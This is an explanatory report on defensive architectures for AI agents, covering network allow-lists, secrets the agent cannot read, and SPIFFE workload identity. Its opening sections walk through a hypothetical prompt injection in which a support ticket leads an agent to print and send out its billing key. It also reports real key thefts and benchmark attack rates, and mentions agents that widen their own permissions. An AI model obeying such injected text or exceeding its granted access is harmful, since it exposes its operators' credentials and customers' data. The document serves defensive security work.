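# Secure reference architectures for AI agents: workload identity, network boundaries and secret management

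## Why is an AI agent dangerous to run with ordinary credentials and an open network?

A secure reference architecture for AI agents is a reusable design for running them that limits the damage if an attacker deceives the model or the model makes a mistake. An agent here is a program in which a language model chooses and calls tools in a loop to complete a task. The tools might search a mailbox, query a database, run a command or change a setting on a live server. The published designs share three principles: the platform can verify each agent's identity, an agent can reach only the network destinations on a list, and an agent can use a password or key without being able to read it. An agent that runs with an ordinary key and can reach the whole internet follows none of these principles, and it shows most clearly why they are needed.

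### How an agent works and where it runs

*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026), which proposes a design for agents on the cluster software Kubernetes, describes the loop in which an agent works. Given a goal, the agent reasons over its context, picks a tool and its arguments, and observes the result, repeating these steps until it decides that it has met the goal. The context is all the text the model works from at a given step: the developer's instructions, the user's request, and everything the tools have returned so far. When a tool fetches a web page, the page's text joins the context, so whoever wrote the page can influence the model's next action.

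Two other features of agents add to the danger. An agent chooses which tools to call, and with what arguments, as it runs, so a reviewer cannot tell from the code what it will do. Many agents also keep notes between sessions, so a misleading passage saved on Monday may still influence the agent on Thursday.

An agent usually runs as a workload, a running program that a platform starts and manages. Containers are a common kind of workload. A container packages a program with the files it needs and isolates it from other containers, though all containers on a machine share the core of its operating system. Kubernetes runs containers across a cluster, a group of machines that operators manage as one system. Its smallest unit is the pod, which holds one or more containers. A namespace is a named partition of the cluster to which operators can attach rules. Unless such rules restrict its traffic,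 a pod can normally connect to any address that the cluster's network can reach.

To be useful, the agent also needs access to other services. An API key is a string that a program sends with each request so that the service will accept the request. A bearer token is a similar string, often with an expiry date, that a service accepts from anyone who presents it. Developers often put these strings in environment variables, which are named settings that a program receives when it starts and can read at any time. A proxy is an intermediary that forwards a program's network requests and can inspect, change or refuse them.

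### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

In a prompt injection attack, an attacker puts instructions in material the agent reads, and the model follows them. The software developer Simon Willison named it after SQL injection, an older attack in which a visitor types database commands into a web form and the database executes them (*The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, 2025).

SQL injection has a complete fix that prompt injection lacks, as David C explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. A programmer can write a database query so that the engine never interprets a visitor's input as a command. A language model has no such separation between commands and data, because it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, whoever supplied it. His example is a recruiter's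 system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a sentence in the CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model may well comply.

Developers can train models to give less weight to instructions inside documents, or mark those documents with special tags. David C regards these as ways to make prompt injection less likely to succeed. He is more critical of filters that look for known phrases, since attackers can reword a request endlessly. He thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as programmers fixed SQL injection, and he suggests thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy".

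The phrase "confused deputy" comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which recounts an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users of the company's compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write in its own directory, which held its usage statistics and the company's billing file. One user named the billing file as the destination for this output. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the billing records.

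The compiler had the right to access that file, but the user didn't. The compiler used its own authority on the user's behalf and had no way to keep that authority separate from the user's. Hardy's remedy was for each party to pass the permission together with the file's name, so that users could pass on only the access they already had.

An agent with its own credentials is a confused deputy of the kind Hardy described, but it can be misused in many more ways. Hardy's user could supply only a file name, while an outsider whose text reaches an agent can supply a whole plan in plain English.

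### One hostile support ticket

In a hypothetical case, a software company runs a support agent in a pod on its cluster. The agent reads new tickets, looks up the customer's account and drafts a reply. It holds an API key for the billing service in an environment variable, has a tool that runs shell commands, and can connect to any address on the internet.

1. An attacker files a ticket about a failed invoice. Below the complaint is a paragraph in the style of an internal procedure: for this error, print the program's environment settings and send them to a diagnostics address.
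2. The agent calls its ticket tool, and the whole text enters the context beside the company's own instructions.
3. The model takes the paragraph for part of the job and runs a command that prints the environment variables. The output, billing key included, goes back into the context.
4. The model runs a second command, which sends that output to the address in the ticket. The attacker controls the address.
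5. From another computer, the attacker presents the key to the billing service, and the service accepts it.

The ticket system, the shell, the network and the billing service all worked as the company had configured them. Nobody broke into the cluster or exploited a software bug. The stolen copy of the key works until someone revokes it, even if the company shuts down the agent's pod.

Something close to this happened in March 2026 to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR (2026) reports that a researcher was running agents on a rented cloud machine behind a login page when a flaw in the application silently disabled the login. An attacker found the machine and got an agent's API key by asking for it. Over three weeks, the attacker used the key to consume about $600,000 worth of model credits, which the model's developer had given METR for free. Unlike in indirect injection,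 the attacker could type to the agent directly, but the weakness was the same: the agent could read its own key, and anyone with the key could spend. METR had no way to cap spending on the key, and staff missed the surge because they were used to odd usage figures from large experiments. The loss was probably limited to credits largely because the researcher had no access to METR's sensitive data.

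Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* reports that Amazon found attackers in October 2026 using agents to collect API keys from exposed AI applications, test them, and pool them to pay for the model calls used in further theft. The open web also contains hostile text. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) reports that separate searches by Google and the security firm Forcepoint found hidden instructions aimed at stealing API keys, deleting files and making payments. Google counted 32% more malicious cases in February 2026 than in November 2025. Many of the other cases were pranks, and neither company found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

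### The three conditions

The theft in the example needed untrusted content (a ticket that anyone could file), private data (the billing key) and a way to communicate externally (the open network). Willison called this combination the "lethal trifecta" in June 2025. He warned that users create it without noticing when they combine tools from different sources through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking agents to the services that act for them. In one case he cites, a single tool server for the code-hosting site GitHub provided all three. It could read public reports that an attacker might have written, open private code, and publish what it found.

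Four months later, Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turned the observation into a design rule. Under the rule, until prompt injection can be reliably detected and refused, an agent should have at most two of three properties within a session: processing untrustworthy input, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and being able to change state or communicate externally. A person or some other reliable check must supervise an agent that needs all three. Meta's example is an email assistant that receives a spam message telling it to forward the inbox to a stranger. The attack fails if the assistant reads mail only from trusted senders, has no access to the real inbox, or cannot email untrusted recipients until a person has checked the draft.

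The rule leaves fewer options for the support agent than it seems to, because the agent has to accept tickets from strangers. The company must therefore restrict either the key or the outward channel. Blocking internet access would stop the fourth step, but the agent could still leak the key in a reply to a customer. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026) describes a researcher's demonstration of a similar attack, in which a coding agent followed commands in a malicious proposal for a code change and leaked secrets during its normal work.

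Meta's third property is also broader than Willison's, which matters because an agent that could issue refunds might pay the attacker without sending any data out. Meta calls the rule a supplement to older principles such as least privilege (giving each program only the access its task requires) and notes that it does not cover an agent's own mistakes.

### Old weaknesses in a new place

*Back to the Future*, by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, describes early deployments that run counter to this analysis and singles out five weak practices. Published on 27 August 2026, it is the first post in a series on agent identity from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

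People share their own passwords and other credentials with agents, and then no record can distinguish the person's actions from the agent's. Captain Compliance's *NIST’s Warning on Agentic AI* gives the example of a log that lists Alice as the approver of a bank transfer, although her password was stored in the agent's configuration.

Developers give agents long-lived API keys and tokens because this is the quickest way to build a working prototype. These credentials do not prove who is presenting them, and they tend to end up unprotected in configuration files and logs. They may also remain valid for years, even if the agent runs for only ten minutes.

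Organisations grant agents access that is far too broad. An agent with a general goal will try several routes to it at machine speed, including some its operators didn't foresee. Fisher and Galluzzo warn that even a tightly limited agent may find a forgotten credential and use it.

Agents on laptops often run under the local user's account and can do everything that user can. Operators rely on approval prompts, but there are so many that people click "allow" by reflex.

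Fisher and Galluzzo stress that identity specialists have fought these habits for decades, but agents make them more dangerous. A conventional script with an overly powerful key does only what its code specifies, so the extra permissions mostly go unused until someone breaks in. With an agent, a support ticket may be enough to trigger their use.

### Assuming the attacker controls the agent

Nobody can guarantee that a model will ignore hostile text, so Podala Narasimha assumes in his design that it will not. He also assumes that after a successful injection, the attacker chooses every later tool call and every argument. "We grant the attacker the agent," he writes, and a reliable limit must still hold under that condition. He considers instructions to the model and filters on its input useful, but not guarantees. David C likewise wants designers to rely mainly on safeguards that contain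 no language model and constrain what the system can do.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) applies the same requirement to agents that are mistaken or misaligned, with no attacker present. It uses the term "effective blast radius" for the harm that remains possible with the controls in place. In its example, a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug, and the code repository contains text instructing the agent to install an unapproved component and disable a security test. The agent may waste time or propose a bad change, but it cannot put that change into production because it doesn't have permission to merge code.

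A serious objection to this demanding assumption is that models have become much harder to fool. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public contest in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to fool 13 leading models. All 13 failed at least once, but only 8,648 attempts succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against the most resistant model to 8.5% against the least. The security firm Gray Swan runs a recurring contest of this kind with government institutes and AI developers, and according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), its scenarios involve irreversible harms such as data theft, data destruction and unintended payments.

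The newer figures are better still. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes these results on an indirect-injection benchmark from the AI company Anthropic:

| Model | Attacker succeeds on one attempt | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 3.1% | 20.0% |

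In September 2026 Anthropic described a later model, Mythos 5.1, as its most robust yet on the external benchmark. For agents that operate a web browser, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports an attack success rate of zero across 129 test scenarios. The best models now do far better than the products Willison criticized in 2025, which boasted of stopping 95% of attacks, a failing rate by the standards of web security.

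This progress lowers the number of incidents but does not limit the damage from each one. Expected loss is roughly the chance that an attack succeeds multiplied by what the attacker gains, and a more resistant model reduces only the chance. Suppose a thousand companies ran the support agent from the example with its key and open network, and each received one ticket as strong as the benchmark's attacks. At a 0.2% success rate, about two of them would lose the key and everything it gives access to.

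Attackers can also try again, since filing another ticket takes almost no effort. The table shows a tenfold rise in the attack success rate for Opus 5 between one attempt and fifteen. Strong attacks on an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, succeeded 4.7% of the time on a single attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within a hundred, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Repetition helps the attacker less than it would if each attempt were independent. In that case, GPT-5.6 Sol's 3.1% rate for one attempt would rise to about 38% for fifteen, but the measured rate is 20%, so some situations evidently resist repeated attacks.

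A test result also covers only the attacks that the testers tried. If each of the 129 browser scenarios counts as one independent trial, even zero successful attacks is statistically compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%.

How much resistance an agent needs therefore depends on the credentials it holds. A 0.2% attack success rate may be acceptable for an agent that summarises public web pages and has no credentials. It is less acceptable for the support agent while its key opens every customer's account. If the key opened only the invoices of the customer who filed the ticket, an attacker who filed one would get only their own invoices, even if every attack succeeded.

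## What do the published reference architectures have in common?

A reference architecture sets out the parts of a system, the connections between them and where each rule takes effect. Each organisation chooses the software for each part. For example, Podala Narasimha's design requires a way to limit an agent's traffic to named hosts, and he shows how to do this on the managed Kubernetes services from Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Amazon's built-in network rules cannot do it, so operators there must add other software.

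A product, unlike a reference architecture, is something an organisation can install. A standard fixes formats so that parts from different makers work together. NVIDIA's *What Is Secure Agent Workspace?* calls the company's design a "deployable reference architecture" and contrasts it with ODIS, an open specification for exchanging information about agents' identities and the authority people delegate to them. A threat list, such as the one the security foundation OWASP publishes for agents, names what can go wrong and suggests general remedies. Podala Narasimha drew on OWASP's list for his own, but he sees his contribution as matching threats to specific controls in a cluster.

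By these definitions, only Podala Narasimha's and NVIDIA's of the four sources compared here are reference architectures. Agyn is a working platform whose makers have published its design. The guidance from six national cyber agencies is a list of recommended practices with no layout of components.

### Podala Narasimha: separate namespaces for agents, tools and code

Podala Narasimha considers agents that maintain infrastructure by reading logs, diagnosing faults and changing live services, and lists ten threats. Outsiders can redirect an agent through text it reads, get it to leak data, plant false notes in its memory or tamper with its tools. A user can exploit the agent's greater authority, and a rogue agent can impersonate a trusted one. The agent may call a legitimate tool with harmful arguments, run code that breaks out of its container, or repeat a failed repair until the outage gets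 worse. It may also be impossible to trace an action to the person who requested it.

Two of his nine principles shape most of the design: the model cannot serve as a security boundary, and every action must pass a checkpoint that the agent cannot avoid. The other seven are to grant minimal permissions, give each agent its own identity, isolate generated code, break Willison's trifecta, let people review and reverse changes, keep a complete record of each request, and cap unsupervised activity. He sorts the controls into seven layers: identity, permissions, isolation of running code, network, tool calls, data and secrets, and detection. Approvals and budgets apply to all seven.

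In the cluster, the agents run in one namespace. The tool servers run in another and hold the secrets, such as API keys and passwords. Code that an agent writes runs in a third namespace, in isolated sandboxes that last for one session and have no credentials or outside network access. A tool gateway between the agents and the tool servers authenticates, checks and logs each call. The agents have no network route to the Kubernetes API server, which handles every request to change the cluster.

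Podala Narasimha traces how the system handles a routine fault, a rise in errors in a shop's checkout service. After an alert, a "planner" agent asks a "reader" agent to summarise the recent logs, which the reader fetches through the gateway. The planner then proposes restarting the service. Because a restart would disrupt live payments, the gateway holds the call until an engineer approves its exact arguments. A tool server then makes the change with its own credentials, and the API server checks the request again. The logs may contain hostile text, but the reader has no tool that changes anything, and the planner, which can propose changes, receives only the reader's summary.

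His configuration files are illustrations, and an operator who copied them unchanged would leave a gap. The sample rule for the API server's final check applies only to accounts in the agents' namespace, so it would not cover the restart request, which comes from a tool server whose account is in a different namespace. His list of components does call for rules that cover both namespaces.

In one published architecture, the trusted components are the software that runs the cluster, the machines' operating systems, the gateway, the policy engines and the service that issues identities. The model, the agent's own program, everything in the agent's context, tool descriptions from unapproved servers and all code the agent writes are untrusted.

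### NVIDIA: a virtual machine for each user

NVIDIA's *Secure Agent Workspace Reference Design*, last updated in June 2026, describes a personal AI assistant that works for one employee for hours or days at a time. The agent runs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, and each employee has a separate one. The employee's laptop only displays the work.

NVIDIA's *What Secure Agent Workspace Is Not* explains that even an assistant that only summarises email or updates a wiki writes and runs code to do so. Containers share a kernel, the core of the operating system, so code that escapes from one container can reach the others through it. Each virtual machine has its own kernel, and a program called a hypervisor keeps the machines apart.

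Podala Narasimha agrees that ordinary containers are too weak for code that agents write. He accepts either Kata Containers, which runs each pod in a small virtual machine, or gVisor, which intercepts a program's requests to the kernel without using a virtual machine. Only Kata would meet NVIDIA's requirement.

NVIDIA divides the system into seven logical planes. Plane 6, for example, contains the sandbox around the agent and a credential proxy, a separate component that holds secrets and adds them to the agent's outgoing requests. NVIDIA's *Reference Architecture* lists four invariants, conditions that must hold at all times:

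- The agent never sees raw credentials.
- The agent never reaches a host that is not on the list.
- The agent cannot alter the system's program files.
- Only operators can create sandboxes, change policy or upgrade the system image.

A company may run the design for some time before all four hold. NVIDIA's *Always-on, Autonomous Agents, Now Safe for the AI Factory* splits adoption into two phases. Phase I puts controls around the virtual machine, including company login, a network allow-list (a list of the only destinations operators permit) and human review before the agent changes important records. Phase II adds the sandbox and the credential proxy. NVIDIA says customers can deploy Phase I today, but a company that stops there may still have agents that can read their own keys.

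NVIDIA's *Enterprise Tool Access Model* lets an agent act only if the destination is on the allowlist, the service accepts the credentials, and the agent has permission for that type of action. An assistant might be able to reach the ticketing system and log in, but still need a person's approval to close a ticket.

NVIDIA's *Security And Governance Model* calls the operating system inside the virtual machine "partially trusted". Operators patch and monitor it, but NVIDIA also plans for an attacker who gains full control of it. The design does not cover attacks on the hypervisor, so a company has to trust whoever runs the hypervisor. The company also has to trust the access broker, the service through which users enter the workspace and agents reach the company's internal network. NVIDIA acknowledges that any route around the broker would undermine the four invariants.

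### Agyn: separate containers within one pod

In *Agyn*, Benkovich and Valkov (2026) describe an open-source platform that their company built for organisations with many agents and users. When a user sends a message, the platform creates a pod for that user and task, gives the agent a new cryptographic identity and attaches the files from the previous session. After five idle minutes, by default, it stops the pod and deletes the identity, so a stolen copy of the identity should soon stop working. But the files remain, so a malicious script that the agent saved would still be there when the user returned.

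Each tool server in the pod runs in its own container beside the agent's, with separate files and processes. The platform gives each secret only to the container that needs it, usually a tool server. Benkovich and Valkov write that a compromised tool server has no view of the agent or of the other tool servers. This holds for files and processes, but the containers share a loopback interface, which programs on the same machine use to communicate. A compromised tool server could send requests to the others, which might carry them out unless they check where the requests come from.

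To reach other services, the agent uses its identity to join an overlay network, a private network that runs on top of the ordinary one. There it can access only the services its rules permit. People define agents in configuration files for Terraform, an infrastructure management tool, so colleagues can review changes before they take effect.

Benkovich and Valkov assume that neither the model nor the agent is trustworthy, even inside the company's network. They trust the platform's services, which create the pods, hand out the secrets and issue the identities. They let the operator decide how strongly to isolate each pod from its host machine. They have not yet finished some features, including a hard cap on spending, which METR also lacked.

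The Agyn paper's comparison of five platforms, including Anthropic's Claude Managed Agents, lists only Agyn as having all seven features compared. It uses the same symbol for "partial support" and "unknown", so it is weak evidence about the competitors.

### The guidance of six national agencies

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (May 2026) is joint guidance with agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. In one of its scenarios, an agent handles support tickets and looks up customers' accounts. The organisation adds a scheduling component from another company without reviewing its permissions, and an attacker compromises that component. The agent still relies on permission decisions made when it started, so the attacker can use the agent's account-management functions. Little separates this agent from the ones that handle billing and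 refunds, so the attacker then moves on to those.

The agencies' recommendations address each of these failures:

- **Identity:** Each agent should have its own cryptographic keys or certificates. Organisations should keep a register of approved agents and refuse access to any agent or key that is not on it.
- **Credentials:** Temporary credentials that expire when the job ends should replace long-lived secrets. For high-impact actions, organisations should issue credentials only at the moment of need.
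- **Permissions:** A central service should check identity and permission for every request. Agents must not change their own privileges, and designers or operators should decide which actions need a person's approval.
- **Segmentation:** High-risk agents should run in separate domains, and agents should not be able to write to the logs.

The agencies tell organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to verify every outside component. They also recommend some measures that depend on AI, such as having a second agent check new tasks against policy. Podala Narasimha would not count such a check as a boundary, because an attacker might fool the second agent too.

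The sources disagree most sharply about which tasks agents should do. The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature. Podala Narasimha's example agent restarts part of a live payments system, and NVIDIA's assistant may read an employee's email and the company's internal code. Both designs assume that strong limits and human approval make such work acceptable now. Podala Narasimha evaluates his design only by analysis, so he has no measurements to answer the agencies' concerns.

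### Three shared principles

| Source | Where the agent loop runs | Who holds secrets | Path outward | Who may change policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Podala Narasimha | In a pod in the agents' namespace; generated code runs in separate sandboxes | Tool servers | Tool gateway, plus a listed model service | The platform team, through version-controlled files |
| NVIDIA | In the user's virtual machine, with its tools | Credential proxy, from Phase II | Firewall with an allow-list for the internet; access broker for the company network | Platform and security teams, through reviewed and signed releases |
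| Benkovich and Valkov | In its own container, in a pod for one user and task | The container that needs them, usually a tool server | Overlay network, to permitted services only | People with a suitable role, through reviewable Terraform files |
| Australian Signals Directorate and partners | In an isolated environment; no layout given | Not specified; credentials should be short-lived | Authenticated connections; human approval where errors are costly | Designers and operators, never the agent |

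The three technical designs differ in almost every component but share three principles: verifiable identity, listed destinations and secrets that the agent cannot read.

The principles depend on one another. If an agent could reach any address, it could bypass the gateway that checks its calls. If it could read its keys, it could leak them through a permitted channel. If several agents shared one identity, the gateway could not determine whose permissions to apply, and operators could not block one agent without blocking the rest.

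If the software company had followed these principles, printing the environment variables would not have revealed the billing key, and the next command could not have reached the attacker's address. The attacker might still have used the support ticket to persuade the agent to request a refund through the billing tool, which the agent could do without seeing the key.

The agencies' guidance fully supports only the principle of verifiable identity. It calls for segmentation, and for human approval of outgoing traffic where a mistake would have serious consequences, but not for a general allow-list of destinations. It also does not tell organisations to keep secrets where agents cannot read them. The agencies recommend short-lived keys, but an agent could still leak one, although the thief would have less time to use it.

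All four sources also keep policy under human control, without which the other limits would be of little use. Podala Narasimha warns that an agent with write access to its own namespace might widen its cloud permissions by editing the settings of its own account. He therefore wants the platform team to control the link between that account and the cloud. In NVIDIA's *Red Hat OpenShift Virtualization Reference Implementation*, people review policy changes in a shared repository, and the workspace checks a digital signature before it applies them.

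These sources did not reach their shared principles independently, so their agreement is not strong evidence that the principles work. All four rely on least privilege, which is decades old. Podala Narasimha and NVIDIA's *Where Secure Agent Workspace Fits* both build on Willison's trifecta. NVIDIA describes a corporate version of the workspace that restricts external communication and a public version that allows wide internet access but has no connection to the company's network.

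### Should the agent share an environment with the code it runs?

The designs differ most over whether the agent loop and the code it runs share one environment. NVIDIA's design puts the agent, its tools and the commands it runs in the user's virtual machine. Podala Narasimha's design runs the loop in one pod and sends generated code to a sandbox outside that pod. Agyn separates the two only partly. Its tool servers are separate from the loop, but a coding agent such as Claude Code presumably runs its shell commands in its own container.

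The choice matters if an agent runs a malicious script. In a shared environment, the script may be able to read the agent's saved conversations or alter its notes and settings, making the agent misbehave in later sessions. NVIDIA's virtual machine should protect other users from the script, and the credential proxy should keep secrets from it, but the script may still corrupt the agent. In Podala Narasimha's design, the agent runs outside the sandbox, and the sandbox has no credentials or network access. The script can influence the agent only through its output, which returns to the agent's context and may contain further hostile instructions.

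NVIDIA's *Where Security Fits in an AI Agent Stack* recommends starting the agent, its tool servers and its plugins inside the same boundary, because an agent that ran outside and treated the sandbox as one more tool could act without using it. This is a good objection to running an agent unrestricted on a laptop with an optional sandbox. It has less force against Podala Narasimha's design, which also confines the agent's own pod. There, an agent that bypassed the sandbox would still have to go through the gateway to change anything.

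Separation has practical drawbacks. A sandbox takes time to start, although Google's managed version keeps some ready and can supply one in under a second. A sandbox without network access cannot download a missing software package. A single virtual machine is simpler for an assistant that works on the same files for a week.

An organisation can combine the two approaches, because a virtual machine for each user protects other users from the agent, and a separate sandbox protects the agent from the code it runs. For riskier work, such as reviewing untrusted code, NVIDIA already offers a fresh pod for each tool call. It also mentions a possible future version, outside the current design, in which the agent runs elsewhere and the workspace only executes its tools.

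## How does an agent prove which workload it is?

A tool gateway can apply the right permissions only if it can identify the agent calling it. Giving every agent its own password would repeat the support agent's problem with the billing key. Suppose the company moves the key from the environment variable to a vault, a service that stores secrets and releases them to programs that log in. The agent now needs a password for the vault, and the obvious place to put it is the same environment variable. An attacker who gets the agent to print its settings then only has to log in to the vault to collect the key.

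A program needs a credential before it can obtain its other credentials, which is called the bootstrapping problem. The platform that started the workload can solve this by checking which machine the workload runs on and how operators configured it, then issuing a signed document with the result. Engineers call this check attestation, and the verified name is a workload identity. *Workload Identity Practices* (Schwenkschuster and Rosomakho, 2026), a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet, describes the same pattern on Kubernetes, on the large clouds and in systems that build and release software.

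Other services can rely on the document because the issuer signs it with a private key that only the issuer holds. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the document is genuine. Public keys are not secret, so a company can copy them to every service that has to recognise its agents.

### How SPIRE issues an identity

The Secure Production Identity Framework For Everyone, or SPIFFE, is an open standard for workload identity. It defines a name format called the SPIFFE ID, a signed document that contains the name, and the Workload API, a local interface from which a workload collects its document. The support agent's name might be `spiffe://example.com/ns/support/sa/ticket-agent`. Here `example.com` is the trust domain, which is everything that one issuer covers, and the rest gives the agent's Kubernetes namespace and service account.

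SPIRE is the project's own implementation of the standard. It has a central server and a small program on every machine. The documentation calls this program the "SPIRE Agent", but we call it the "helper" here because it contains no language model. Before a workload can get an identity, an operator registers it with the server by listing the properties a process must have to receive a given SPIFFE ID.

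SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* follows the process on a machine in Amazon's cloud. Applied to the support agent, the main steps are these:

1. The helper starts, obtains a document from Amazon that identifies the machine, and sends it to the SPIRE server.
2. The server checks the document with Amazon. It may also request further details, such as the group of machines to which this one belongs.
3. The server gives the helper an identity of its own, along with the registration entries for workloads that may run on that machine.
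4. The helper requests a certificate for each of those workloads. The server signs the certificates, and the helper stores them.
5. The support agent starts and calls the Workload API. It presents no password.
6. The helper finds out from the operating system which process is calling. It then looks up that process's properties, such as its user ID, namespace and service account.
7. If the properties match a registration entry, the helper hands over the certificate and its private key.

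The first two steps verify the machine (node attestation), and the last three verify the process (workload attestation). SPIRE needs both because a helper on an attacker's machine could report false process properties. The server sends each helper only the entries for its machine, so an attacker who takes over one machine can collect the identities of the workloads registered there but not those of the whole company, unless operators have registered every workload to every machine.

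A little of the bootstrapping problem remains. The helper needs the server's public keys in advance, or it might connect to an impostor. If no platform can identify the machine, an operator may have to supply a join token, which is a shared secret, though it expires once the helper has used it. Some machines can instead use a private key held in a security chip.

How reliably a certificate identifies a workload also depends on the registration entry. If the entry lists only a namespace, every pod in that namespace can obtain the support agent's certificate. The gateway would then accept a call from any of those pods as coming from the support agent, even though SPIRE had worked correctly.

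### Certificates, tokens and mutual TLS

SPIFFE's identity document comes in two formats. One is an X.509 certificate, the kind websites use, which ties a name to a public key. The other is a JSON Web Token (JWT), a short signed text that a program attaches to a request.

Certificates make mutual TLS possible. In ordinary TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, a bank's server proves its identity with a certificate, and the customer then types a password. In mutual TLS, both programs present certificates, and each proves that it holds the matching private key by signing part of the opening exchange. The tool gateway can then read the agent's SPIFFE ID from its certificate and look up what the agent may do, while the agent can confirm that it has reached the real gateway. A thief who copies the certificate without the private key cannot impersonate the agent.

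A JWT is more convenient when a request passes through intermediaries, because the TLS connection may end before the request reaches its destination. But an ordinary JWT is a bearer token, so anyone who copies it can use it until it expires. Schwenkschuster and Rosomakho therefore recommend tying JWTs to a private key as well, where both sides support this.

Credentials in both formats are short-lived. By default, SPIRE's certificates last an hour and its JWTs last five minutes. The helper renews certificates before they expire, and a workload can receive new ones over a connection it keeps open, so nobody has to replace keys by hand.

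Red Hat's *Zero trust AI agents on Kubernetes* (2026) reports a two-week trial of these mechanisms. An engineer deployed three AI agents, a coordinator, a worker and a critic, on Kagenti, an early-stage platform that automatically gives each agent's pod a SPIFFE identity and renews its certificate. The network required mutual TLS. When he called an agent from a pod in an unauthorised namespace, the connection closed before the agent received anything. However, his rules admitted any caller from the agents' own namespace without using their separate identities, so a compromised critic could have called the coordinator. He tested the block with an ordinary request and did not try to steal or forge an identity.

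### Kubernetes tokens and access to the cloud

Kubernetes has its own identity system, which many companies use without SPIRE. Each pod runs under a service account, a named identity within its namespace. When a pod starts, the kubelet (the program that manages pods on each machine) requests a signed JWT from the API server and puts it in a file inside the pod.

Operators can limit such a token by audience, which is the service meant to receive it. If the support agent presents an outside supplier with a token that also lists the cluster's API server as an audience, a dishonest supplier could pass the token to the API server and act as the agent inside the cluster. Schwenkschuster and Rosomakho recommend a separate single-audience token for each destination.

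Operators can also limit a token's lifetime, but the default lifetimes are long. The example token in the IETF draft is valid for 365 days. Kubernetes automatically puts a token in every pod and extends its lifetime to a year so that older programs that read the file only once keep working, although the kubelet replaces the file about every hour. Red Hat therefore has some reason to call these tokens long-lived by default. An agent that never needs to contact the API server should not have this token, and operators can stop Kubernetes from adding it. For other destinations, they can request tokens that last as little as ten minutes.

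The same tokens can replace permanent cloud keys stored in the cluster. An administrator first tells the cloud provider to trust tokens from a particular cluster and service account. The pod then sends its token to the provider's exchange service, which checks the signature, issuer, audience and account name and returns a temporary credential. Amazon's Security Token Service returns credentials for a role, which is a named set of permissions, while Microsoft's Entra ID returns an access token. On Google's managed Kubernetes, a program on each machine makes the exchange for the pod.

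This arrangement, called federation, works only with services that recognise the platform's tokens. If the billing service accepts only an API key, some component still has to hold that key. Federation also depends on the receiving service checking tokens carefully. In an intrusion that Microsoft named Storm-0558, attackers obtained a signing key meant for consumer accounts and used it to forge tokens, which business and government systems accepted because of a validation failure. The attackers took more than 60,000 emails from one US agency, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA and NIST Issue Guidance to Protect Cloud Identity Tokens*.

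### How the credential reaches the agent

A platform can deliver an identity credential in an environment variable, in a file or through a local interface such as SPIFFE's Workload API. Cloud machines have a similar interface, the metadata service, at a fixed address that only the machine can reach. The first three columns of the table draw on Schwenkschuster and Rosomakho, and the last column shows how each method applies to an agent that can run shell commands.

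| Delivery | Renewal while the program runs | Typical weakness | What a deceived agent could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment variable | Impossible, because the value is fixed at the start | Monitoring and debugging tools copy it into logs | Print its settings |
| File | The platform rewrites the file, and the program must read it again | Loose file permissions, or a file path that an outsider can manipulate | Print the file |
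| Local interface | On request, or over an open connection | An outsider tricks the program into sending a request to it | Send the request itself |

Environment variables are the worst way to give an agent its identity credentials. The August 2026 revision of Schwenkschuster and Rosomakho's draft forbids this in production wherever the platform offers another method. With files or a local interface, credentials renew automatically and leak by accident less often.

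Workload identity gives much less protection against an attacker who controls the agent. Some metadata services refuse requests without a special header, which stops an outsider who can choose only the address that a program contacts, but an agent with a shell can add the header. The IETF draft also requires that untrusted input never influence how a program reads its credential files or contacts the local interface. A conventional web server can meet this requirement with careful code, but an agent that reads strangers' tickets and runs commands cannot meet it in the same way.

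Scripts that the agent writes raise the same difficulty. If a SPIRE registration entry lists only the namespace and service account, every process in the pod matches it, including these scripts. Requiring a particular user ID helps only if the scripts run under a different one. Podala Narasimha's design avoids the problem by running generated code in a separate sandbox.

Another option is to keep the certificate and private key out of the agent's container. In a service mesh, a layer of proxies that carry traffic between workloads, the platform gives them to a proxy, which sets up mutual TLS for the agent. A hostile command could still send requests through the proxy as the agent, but it could not copy the key and use it from another computer.

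### A 30-second task with a one-hour token

Suppose a platform starts a new pod for a 30-second task and gives it a bearer token valid for an hour. A thief could keep using the token for up to 59.5 minutes after the task ends, or 99.2% of its lifetime. At ten requests a second, a script could make up to 35,700 requests in that time.

Tokens that outlive their tasks also accumulate. If the company runs one such task after another, it starts 120 an hour, and 120 tokens are valid at any moment, 119 of them for finished tasks. If it always had a hundred running at once, 11,900 valid tokens would be for finished tasks.

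| Token lifetime | Time left after a 30-second task | Valid tokens for each task running |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 59 minutes 30 seconds | 120 |
| 10 minutes | 9 minutes 30 seconds | 20 |
| 5 minutes | 4 minutes 30 seconds | 10 |

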